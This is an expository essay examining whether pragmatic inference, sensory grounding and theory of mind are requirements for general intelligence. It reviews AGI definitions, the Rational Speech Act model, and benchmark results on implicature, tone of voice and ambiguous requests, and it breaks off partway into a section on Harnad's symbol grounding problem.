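# Pragmatics, sensory grounding and human psychology as requirements for general intelligence

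## What it means to call an ability a requirement for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Researchers disagree about how far existing systems fall short of that, and much of the disagreement concerns abilities that most people use all day without noticing. Some hold that no machine will match human intelligence in general until it reliably grasps what speakers mean, interprets the world through senses and understands how people think. Others reply that AI systems largely have these abilities already, will gain them with further progress, or can do without them for the most important work.

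When a dinner host glances at the clock and mentions how early she has to be up tomorrow, her guests go to find their coats, though she has not asked anyone to leave. Linguists call this pragmatics: context and a speaker's intentions give an utterance a meaning beyond its literal content. The sensory ability is at work when a cook looks into a tray, sees seven eggs, and so knows something about her kitchen that she can act on. Philosophers use the word "grounding" for the connection between a symbol, such as the word "egg", and the thing in the world it is about. The psychological ability, which psychologists call theory of mind, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and to predict their behaviour from them. Someone uses it when they save a criticism for after the meeting because a colleague would be annoyed to hear it in front of the boss. These abilities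 overlap. The dinner guests had to guess what the host wanted in order to take the hint, and a guest who missed her glance at the clock had less evidence for that guess.

### Language models and multimodal models

The systems in dispute are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it on an enormous body of text. They have it predict the next word (or fragment of a word) at each point in a passage, then adjust the values so that the word that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that good prediction takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, it is easier to predict the end of a sentence about a glass bottle falling onto a concrete floor if you know that glass shatters.

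Training on prediction alone produces a system that continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes two later stages of training. With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. With o1, in December 2024, OpenAI trained a model to write out long intermediate reasoning and let it use more computation on each question, which improved its results in mathematics and coding.

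A multimodal model also takes in images, sound or video. One common method is to cut each picture into small patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers like those the network uses for words, and train the network on large collections of pictures paired with text. The most capable models now combine several kinds of input in this way, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

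Even a text-only model has a kind of input channel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), treats text as a separate form of perception that humans lack, since people can take in writing only by sight or touch. Converting text into numbers loses information, and the paper cites models' trouble with spelling as a symptom.

### Three senses of "requirement"

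The sentence "general intelligence requires this ability" can mean three things. An ability is a definitional requirement if general intelligence includes it by definition. It is a developmental requirement if a system cannot acquire the other abilities without it. It is a practical requirement if no system can do a given kind of work without it, however general intelligence is defined.

Whether general intelligence requires sight depends on what "requires" means. Under a definition of AGI that lists visual perception, a system that cannot see is not AGI, however good it is at mathematics. But sight is not required for intelligence to develop, at least in humans, since people born blind learn to reason, tell jokes and run businesses. In the practical sense, the claim is incomplete until the speaker names the work. A system needs sight to check eggs for cracks from a camera image, but not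 to prepare a tax return from typed figures.

The three claims also differ in what evidence could refute them. No experiment can refute a definition, though people can argue that it is a poor one. A single system that acquired all the other abilities without the one in question would refute the developmental claim, and a single system that did the named work without it would refute the practical one. Burnell and colleagues are fairly careful to separate these kinds of claim. They write that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties on their list does not match the generality of human intelligence. This follows from how they set up the list. They also expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complex dealings with people, but they call for empirical work to establish that link.

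Workarounds make the practical claim harder to judge. Suppose a text-only model sends a photograph to a separate egg-counting program and gets back the number seven. The job is done, but it is unclear whether the system has the ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because the parts of modern systems are increasingly hard to separate. But *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) warns that systems can be brittle when developers use strengths in some areas to compensate for weaknesses in others, which it calls "capability contortions". Its main example is memory. A model that cannot store what it learned yesterday can reread a huge transcript instead, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. For a practical requirement, testing the whole system seems right,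 as long as the test includes cases where the workaround might fail.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader capacity. Language would then be sufficient for general ability, and there would be little reason to think a system needs sight or touch to develop it. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

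### What "robust", "hard" and "unsolved" have to mean

Nobody disputes that AI systems can understand some hints and count some eggs. The disputed claim is that they do not do so robustly, or that the problem remains hard or unsolved. No result could count against that claim unless the person making it says how to measure it.

Robustness concerns the worst cases as well as the average. A model that counts 95 trays out of 100 correctly may slip at random, or it may fail on every tray that mixes brown and white eggs. The average is the same, and only one of these models is any use to a farm with mixed hens. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) puts the point in numbers with the visual scores of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. GPT-5 earned 50% of the available points for perception, 67% for generating images, and nothing for visual reasoning or for scanning a complex scene. With weights of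 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the ordinary weighted average is

0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 67 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.1.

The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a single zero makes the product zero. (The paper's figure is 1.1, which implies a tiny positive number in place of each zero.) The choice between 40 and 1 depends on whether strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues, who produced the underlying scores, give credit for visual reasoning only if a system is proficient at all of several tasks, so GPT-5's zero means that it fell short on at least one task, though it may still have answered some items correctly.

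The required success rate matters just as much. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could work independently for 12 hours at a required success rate of 50%, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Two people could both read this result correctly and still disagree about whether the model is robust.

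A model may also fail a test because of the test's circumstances, even if it has the skill being tested. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) starts with tasks that a model can solve alone, then checks which of them it still solves in a calm team and which it still solves under the test's own conditions. A model that fails only under the test's conditions has the skill in a fragile form. The same design would suit tests of how models handle hints and annoyed colleagues, since a model might reason well about these in a tidy written scenario but misread them in a long, messy conversation.

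A claim that a task is hard for AI needs a comparison with people and a date. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, while the leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Such a large gap soon stopped being typical. The successor test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) reads the lower score as closer to a measure of the model and the higher one as a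 measure of a whole system tuned for the purpose. Both results are real, so a claim about what is hard for AI has to specify whether it refers to the model or the whole system.

The comparison also depends on which people the system is measured against. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, doing the same tasks under the same conditions with the same tools. An earlier DeepMind scheme, Levels of AGI, uses people who are skilled at the task. Todd defends that choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers don't hire people at random. The choice matters a great deal for a task like calming an angry customer, but hardly at all for counting eggs.

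A test can compare systems with people by checking whether their answers are correct or whether they match the answers people give. *CogGym* (2026) measures the match, using 50 language models and 258 experiments on human common sense. It reports R², the share of the variation in human judgments that a model's responses account for. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video, while two halves of the human answers agree with each other at 0.92 or more. A model could lose points by being more accurate than people, so a low score would be a weak reason to doubt that it can count eggs. A low score would be a stronger reason to doubt that it can foresee a colleague's annoyance, because that task is to predict a human reaction.

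An ability is "unsolved" until a system matches a stated group of people on new and altered test items, at a stated success rate, without failing badly on any common type of case. Evidence can settle whether a system meets this standard, which draws on two sets of recommendations for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on material that closely resembles the tests, so they advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or write similar new ones, and they usually treat passing a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues want private test items, outside verification and a variety of formats.

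### Definitions of general intelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in whether they mention the three abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is based on output and, as 吴 observes, does not list emotion or human-like thought among its conditions. Perception and social understanding are practical requirements only to the extent that most valuable work needs them. That extent depends on whether physical jobs are included. Robots still succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 figure cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

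Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They reject economic value as a measure, noting that the iPhone generates billions of dollars and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test data. The list has ten broad abilities worth ten percentage points each, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI. Visual and auditory processing are two of the ten. Theory of mind is a two-point item under reasoning, and full marks require human-level accuracy on two published tests. The table lists the parts that bear on perception and psychology, with long-term memory for comparison.

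| Component | Points available | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Visual, auditory and cross-modal working memory | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All other components | 60 | 27 | 43 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

At least 28 of the 100 points depend directly on sight or hearing, while theory of mind accounts for two. Some social ability counts elsewhere, such as recognising facial expressions under visual processing. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, 16 were in the three sensory rows, ten were in long-term memory and none were in theory of mind. So on this definition, the senses accounted for a large part of GPT-5's shortfall from AGI, and psychology, as the tests measured it, did not. These proportions depend on the chosen weights. Hendrycks and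 colleagues weight the ten abilities equally for breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also advise against relying on the total, because a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

These scores are old for this field. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relies on their published scores. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so the table shows what the definition counts but is a poor guide to how a current model would score.

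The DeepMind framework of March 2026 covers these abilities more fully. Perception is one of its ten faculties and explicitly includes visual counting, which is almost exactly the egg tray example. Social cognition is another, and it covers reading faces and tone of voice, theory of mind, and skills such as cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile showing where a system falls within the human range on each faculty, rather than a single score. A system below the human median on any faculty would have a significant weakness. But the researchers had no results for real systems, and they found large gaps in the available tests, including those for social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the missing evaluations.

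The two lists treat a missing sense differently. Burnell and colleagues add in a footnote that a system may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement, on the ground that they are measuring the mind and not its sensors, yet a blind professor could lose 14 points or more on their scale. A score of 100% describes the range of abilities in a typical educated adult, so it can't also serve as a list of what intelligence requires.

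Other definitions don't mention any of the three abilities. Huxiu compares OpenAI's and DeepMind's approaches with those of François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, who looks at how efficiently a system learns, and Anthropic, which looks at how much AI speeds up scientific research. Agüera y Arcas thinks generality arrived with the first large language models, even though they were clumsy, because generality is separate from level of skill (a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow). AGI Society noted that when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether a critic who points to a miscounted tray of eggs is contradicting them.

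Of the three abilities, pragmatics has the weakest place, since neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Burnell and colleagues list it separately. The closest abilities on both lists are language comprehension and theory of mind, and whoever writes the questions for a test of either decides whether to include anything like the host's remark about her early start.

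## Pragmatics: working out what a speaker means

To test whether a machine can take the dinner host's hint, you first need an account of how her guests take it. The literal meaning of her sentence, which they get from vocabulary and grammar, is only that she has to be up early, and it would be the same if she said it to her husband at breakfast. Pragmatics explains how the guests also understand that she wants them to leave.

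The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in 1975. People in conversation, he argued, expect one another to contribute whatever the conversation needs at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
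- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Speakers break these maxims all the time, often on purpose. Listeners usually assume that the speaker is still cooperating, so they look for something the speaker might have meant that would fit that assumption.

Suppose you ask a friend whether a new restaurant is any good and she says, "The chairs are very comfortable." The remark seems irrelevant. But she has eaten there, she knows what you want to find out, and she would presumably have praised the food if she could. You conclude that the food is bad and that she would rather not say so. Grice called this an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it and the listener must infer. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. Your friend could add "and the food is even better", but she would contradict herself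 if she added that the chairs were uncomfortable.

Indirect requests work similarly. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, give the example of someone who remarks that the kitchen is a bit warm. The listener is in the kitchen too, so the remark tells him nothing new. If he is standing by the window, the remark makes sense as a request to open it. People may speak indirectly to be polite. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that requests, refusals and criticisms are often what linguists call face-threatening, and that politeness softens the threat.

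Irony openly breaks the maxim of quality. A commuter sees that the railway has cancelled her train for the third time this week and says, "Wonderful." Everyone on the platform knows she can't mean it, so they take her to mean roughly the opposite. Someone who hasn't seen the departures board might think she has had good news.

A presupposition is something a remark takes for granted. "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king, and so does "The king of France is not bald", even though that sentence is a denial. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, use the first example to show that to reply well, a person must notice the false assumption, decide to challenge it instead of giving an age, and word the correction.

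### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's account does not specify how confident a listener should be in an implicature. The Rational Speech Act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, treats the inference as a probability calculation. In the model, a listener reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener.

Suppose a shopkeeper opens a box of eggs and says, "Some of the eggs are cracked." Strictly speaking, this is true even if every egg is cracked. Most people would still conclude that some are intact, because he would have said "all" if they were all cracked.

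Write w for a possible state of the world, u for an utterance and P(w) for how probable the listener thought w was beforehand. Let ⟦u⟧(w) equal 1 if u is literally true in w and 0 if it is false. The model then has three steps:

L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) × P(w)

S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(w | u) − C(u)])

L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the values on the right-hand side are scaled to add up to 1 across all the options. L₀ is the literal listener, who rules out the worlds in which the utterance is false and otherwise keeps the prior probabilities. S₁ is the speaker, who prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the true world. C(u) is the cost of an utterance, such as the effort of saying it. α is the speaker's rationality, and the higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. L₁ is the pragmatic listener, who works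 backwards from the utterance to the world that would have made this speaker choose it.

The egg example needs two worlds, "not all" (some eggs are cracked and some are not) and "all", each with a prior probability of 1/2. The shopkeeper can say "some" or "all". Both utterances have zero cost, so the speaker's formula reduces to L₀ raised to the power α.

The literal listener who hears "some" assigns each world a probability of 1/2, because "some" is true in both. If the listener hears "all", they are certain of the "all" world.

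In the "not all" world the shopkeeper can truthfully say only "some", so he says it with probability 1. In the "all" world, "some" gets a weight of (1/2)^α and "all" gets a weight of 1. The probability that he says "some" there is therefore

(1/2)^α ÷ (1 + (1/2)^α) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2^α),

which is 1/3 when α is 1 and 1/17 when α is 4.

The pragmatic listener compares how likely the shopkeeper was to say "some" in each world. The equal priors cancel, so the probability of "not all" is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 3/4 at rationality 1, and 1 ÷ (1 + 1/17) = 17/18 at rationality 4. The word "some" still means "at least one", so the entire shift from 1/2 comes from the listener's assumptions about why the shopkeeper chose that word.

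These results depend heavily on which alternatives the model includes. If the shopkeeper can also say "some but not all" without penalty, the implicature disappears. At rationality 1 he says plain "some" with probability 1/3 in both worlds, so the listener's confidence in "not all" returns to 1/2. Penalizing the longer phrase restores the implicature. Skewed priors can also produce implausible results. If the listener saw the box fall down the stairs and is 90% sure that every egg is cracked, the original two-utterance model raises her confidence in "not all" only from 10% to 19% at rationality 1, and to 22% at rationality 4. A real listener would probably conclude that a few eggs had survived.

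Most researchers specify the alternatives by hand, which works for the egg example but not for open conversation. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) used language models to propose and evaluate the alternatives. The language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives. Their evaluations were better when they were asked for intuitive judgements than when they were asked for the measures the theories call for.

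### How language models score on written tests

Early language models were poor at implicature. In 2022, Laura Ruis and co-authors tested models on short exchanges in which a yes-or-no question gets an indirect answer, such as "Did you leave fingerprints?" followed by "I wore gloves." Models trained only to predict text did little better than guessing, while some that had also learned to follow instructions did much better. People averaged about 86% correct. In 2023, Jennifer Hu and co-authors compared people and models on multiple-choice questions about a wider range of phenomena. According to Cao and colleagues, the gaps were largest for humour, irony and remarks that flout one of Grice's maxims.

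A fairly small model can now match the human averages on both sets of questions. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from 2025. They had it write 6,000 short situations, each with a question about what someone meant, and discard the half it judged worse. They then told it to answer by comparing what the speaker had said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else, which is close to the reasoning in the Rational Speech Act model. They kept about 2,800 of the answers and trained the model on them without the instruction, so that it would reason this way unprompted. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded answers that the model itself judged correct, and no person labelled any of the training data.

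| Test | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (the questions Hu and co-authors used) | 81.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Ludwig (indirect yes-or-no answers) | 82.7% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA ("table six wants the bill") | 71.8% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

A control version had the same training, but with a general instruction to think about the pragmatic meaning. It scored 84.6%, 84.3% and 76.2%, which means that much of the gain came from practice of any kind. The comparison with alternatives added one to four points, and on PragMega the difference was well within the margin of error.

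Cao and colleagues tested eight models on a harder set of 1,886 multiple-choice items, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Most items are brief, but 60 in each language use longer dialogue from a television comedy, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the 60 dialogue items in their language. The table shows the percentage correct on these dialogue items.

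| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Average of eight models | 41.7 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 42.3 | 52.3 | 49.0 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise that every model did worse on the long dialogues than on purpose-written items of the same kinds, and that most scored below the native speakers. But the models' average includes several small models, two of them with four billion parameters or fewer. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the human average in five of the six columns and missed it by one point in the sixth, even though the researchers had turned its built-in reasoning off or down to the minimum. The human samples are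 small, so these margins are rough. Still, the best model is the better guide to what machines can do, and on this test it did at least as well as an average native speaker.

Performance is less even across languages and cultures. The four Chinese models averaged 67% on the English items and 71% on the Chinese ones, while the four American models averaged 66% on the English items and 56% on the Chinese ones. Llama-3.3-70B got 10% of the Chinese humour items right, which is worse than guessing.

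Politeness is a hard test because its rules can reverse the literal meaning of what people say. In the Persian custom of taarof, people make offers they expect to be refused, and refuse offers they mean to accept. A taxi driver may say the ride is free, but the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tests models on taarof in role-play scenarios. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, frontier models fell more than 40% short of native speakers where custom called for taarof, and defaulted to Western directness. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) suggests this is probably because the models learned mostly from text in other languages, whose speakers expect different behaviour. Many people from outside Iran would also fail the test, so it shows a gap in cultural knowledge. The models it covers are more than a year old.

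### Reading too little or too much into a remark

When models misread the items in *PILAPS*, they mostly take the speaker too literally. Literal readings made up 79% of their errors on purpose-written English items. On the long Chinese dialogues with irony, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors, compared with 15% of native speakers' errors.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) found the opposite mistake. It paired each of 300 everyday questions with several contexts that change what the question implies. If a father sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game, he is telling her to stop and do it. If a panicking student asks her classmates the same question, she is letting them know that she hasn't done hers. Most of the wrong options would be right in another context, so a model can't succeed just by matching words.

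On the 400 hardest items, the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, compared with 88% for people. (The paper's introduction gives the best score as 76%, for GPT-4o, but its results table lists that model at 62%.) In one item, an older sibling confidently offers to carry shopping for a younger one who is struggling with it. People read this as a kind offer, but models chose the reading "You clearly can't handle that by yourself", apparently because of the word "confidently". Models tended to focus on one detail and draw a stronger or more hostile conclusion than the context supports.

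The 21-point gap exaggerates the difference between models and people. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the answer, so those annotators had to average at least 80%. They then chose many of the hard items because the annotators disagreed with the answer GPT-4o assigned when it wrote the item. On the full set of items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

Both kinds of error come from misjudging how much a context supports. The training in *PRAGREST* helped with only one of them. On PragMega, it cut literal-reading errors from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22, but it did not reduce unsupported inferences. Similarly, when Cao and colleagues asked models to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering, a smaller share of the errors were literal, but many of the new answers were wrong in other ways.

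### What a high score can hide

Models may have seen the answers to these tests during training. PragMega and Ludwig have been public for years, and fans have posted transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* online. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes, but they kept the wording of the dialogue, and the correct answer to each humour item is the original punchline. A model that had memorised the script would have an advantage over a person who had never watched the show. Park and colleagues give an example of how exposure can affect scores. A rival training method that used modified Ludwig items raised the smaller Qwen model's Ludwig score from 80.3% to 82.8%, while its PragMega score fell from 73.4% to 69.8%.

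Memory is unlikely to explain everything. The model that Park and colleagues trained practised on situations it had written itself, and its average score also rose from 7.8 to 8.1 on AltPrag, a test in which models give interpretations in their own words. However, another language model scored the answers, and no comparable human score exists.

Multiple choice makes the task easier because the correct interpretation is among the options, whereas listeners in conversation have to find it themselves. It can also cause a sensible answer to be marked wrong. In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) asked models to interpret wordless replies. In one item, someone asks for help moving house and the other person stays silent. The correct answer is that the silence is a refusal. More than half of the models' errors were vague descriptions,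 such as that one person asked a question and the other did not respond. These descriptions were accurate but still mistakes, because the instructions asked for the underlying intent. Part of the problem may be that the models misunderstood what kind of answer was required.

Sometimes people don't agree on the answer. Native speakers chose the scripted punchline only about two-thirds of the time, so Gemini's higher score on humour means it agreed with the scriptwriters more often than native speakers did. Whether that shows a better understanding of humour is debatable. Arai and Ren dropped about a fifth of their items because they did not reach the required four-fifths agreement. This makes scoring simpler, but in real conversations a good listener has to recognise when a remark is ambiguous.

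Finally, a model that recognises good replies may not produce them. Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 models on both abilities, using the same material. One task used questions in German that presuppose something false about politics. On the harder of the two question sets, GPT-4o correctly judged 63% of the replies it was shown but challenged the false assumption in only 38% of its own. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored 38% and 10%. Another task tested the choice between words such as "a" and "the". For example, "a sun" is odd when there is only one. Qwen3-14B judged 98% of these sentences correctly but chose the right word only 42% of the time.

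On the word-choice task, the two newest models showed the opposite gap. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly. The study did not test either on the false presuppositions, because that comparison used replies that people had already labelled. The gap means that a model's score for choosing interpretations is weak evidence of how it will talk to people. It doesn't show that the model has no real grasp of pragmatics, because people also show a gap between the two roles, and children typically understand more than they can say.

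### Silence, gesture and tone of voice

Much of what people convey is not in their words. The guests saw the host glance at the clock, and the other commuters would have known from a flat voice that "Wonderful" was ironic.

Eo and Lim wrote 50 situations and gave each one four kinds of reply: silence, a facial expression, a movement, and an indirect reply in words. Language models received the replies as text, with dots for silence, an emoji for the face and a description in brackets for the movement. Six students answered 91% of the wordless items correctly and 99% of the verbal ones. The best model, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, scored 76% and 94%, and GPT-4o scored 46% and 82%. The models did worst on silence, averaging 45%.

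All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones improved when the prompt included a few worked examples. A few examples are not enough to teach a model what silence means in human life, but they can show it that the question is about intent. At least some of the gap was therefore probably a failure to apply what the model already knew. Because the test is in text, it doesn't measure whether a model would notice a real pause or glance.

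Speech models, which take in sound directly, do face that problem. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) took 353 questions and instructions from standard tests and wrote a neutral and a frustrated version of each. A speech synthesiser then read both versions in a neutral and a frustrated voice, giving 1,412 clips. The researchers asked eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, to ignore the words and say whether the voice sounded frustrated.

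When the wording was neutral, no model reported frustration in more than 3.1% of the frustrated-sounding clips. Ten people heard short excerpts from 50 of the items and were right 65% of the time, while every model scored between 48% and 50% on the same excerpts. Guessing would give 50%. The frustration was hard even for people to hear, as they missed 44% of the frustrated clips, and a synthetic voice may not sound like an annoyed customer.

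The models can detect some emotion in speech, since seven of the eight recognised strong anger performed by actors in at least 73% of clips. They also detected frustration in the wording of 40% to 75% of clips, even though they were instructed to disregard the words. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) describes the same pattern in research on sarcasm, where people can recognise sarcasm from tone alone but models tend to rely on the words when these are available.

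Luo and colleagues also examined two models whose internal values are public. They trained a simple classifier to tell the frustrated voice from the neutral one using those values. At an early stage of sound processing, the classifier was right 67% of the time for one model and 69% for the other. By the time the models answered, its accuracy had fallen to 61% and 54%. The models pick up some information about tone but don't use it when they answer. Better training might fix this without any new kind of sensor.

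The study also shows how easily evaluators can mistake a model's insensitivity for skill. For seven of the eight models, a frustrated voice had no detectable effect on how many questions they answered correctly. An evaluator who looked only at those answers might praise the models for staying calm with annoyed users.

### When a request leaves something out

If you ask someone to pass you the blue mug and there are two, they will probably ask which one you mean. In the Rational Speech Act model, the listener still assigns roughly equal probability to each mug after hearing the request. Requests like this test everyday pragmatics better than most multiple-choice questions do, because the listener has to notice the ambiguity without being told about it.

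Real requests usually leave out information. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, a system that searches for sources and writes a report. In 176 of 203 cases where a researcher reworded a request after seeing the answer, the final version included information missing from the first, such as a time period or a technical term.

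They then removed this kind of information from questions in existing tests and gave the questions to three agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. The agents' reports covered less of what the original questions asked for, but their citations were as accurate as before. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of four conditions, these reports lost more quality than those in which the agent noticed nothing, perhaps because the agents noticed only the larger gaps.

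The agents in that study had no instructions about incomplete requests. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models working on office tasks with missing details had a tool to ask the user questions. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, they were on average almost halfway through the work. The tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), where the question tool had access to the original, complete instructions, so asking could have recovered the missing details.

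A model can also guess what an ambiguous request means and be right, in which case its final score doesn't reveal the guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use a website on a person's behalf while receiving images from that person's point of view. On 28 tasks with ambiguous requests, four models chose the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. The agent had received an answer that settled which item the person meant in only three of the 78.

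A good listener weighs the chance of misunderstanding against the nuisance of interrupting, and these agents mostly don't seem to do that. An assistant who asks about every detail is tiresome, and a wrong guess about a mug does little harm. But a person about to order the wrong medicine or delete the wrong file would want to be asked.

### Missing ability or uneven reliability?

Results from written conversation suggest that models can infer what speakers mean, since some do well on tasks that require it and others improve a lot with a little help. Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well as native speakers or better on long comic dialogues. Qwen3-14B reached human averages after training on fewer than 3,000 examples it had generated itself, which could not have added much new information about people. In Arai and Ren's tests, more careful instructions alone raised the score of GPT-5 Nano, a small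 model, from 41% to 73%.

The extra practice and instructions may partly have taught models what the test-setters want, and the unsupported inferences that remained after training are evidence for this. But a model that had only learned the format of one test should not improve on several tests with different formats, including one with free-form answers. For written English and Chinese, the evidence therefore suggests that the best models can usually work out what a speaker means, but sometimes read too literally or infer too much from a single detail.

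When the words were neutral, all eight speech models did no better than chance at detecting mild frustration from tone of voice, so for practical purposes they lacked the ability. The failure to ask about ambiguous requests, which can leave a user with the wrong item, is harder to classify. Models can ask questions, and GPT-5.2 often did. Developers may have trained them to put finishing a task ahead of checking what the task is, in which case the problem is habit more than comprehension.

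The standard set out earlier requires a system to match a stated group of people on new and altered items without failing badly on any common type of case. Models come close to this standard for short written exchanges in major languages. They do not yet meet it for conversation as a whole, because they fail badly on mildly annoyed voices and incomplete requests, which are among the most common cases. The practical requirement for pragmatics therefore already seems within reach for a system that answers written complaints, but less so for one that takes complaints over the phone.

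## Whether words can have meaning for a system without senses

A program trained only on text can answer a customer's complaint about broken eggs by apologising, giving a refund and suggesting a sturdier box, even though it has never had any contact with an egg. Whether the word "egg" means anything to it is the kind of question philosophers were asking decades before language models existed. Some of them think that words get their meaning only through the senses. If they are right, a text-only system lacks something that no amount of further text could give it.

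### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He started from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The people outside read his replies as good Chinese, though he doesn't know what they mean. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes the passage in which Harnad asked how meaning could be "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

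Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each string of characters is defined by other strings, so you could keep looking them up forever without finding out what any of them refers to.

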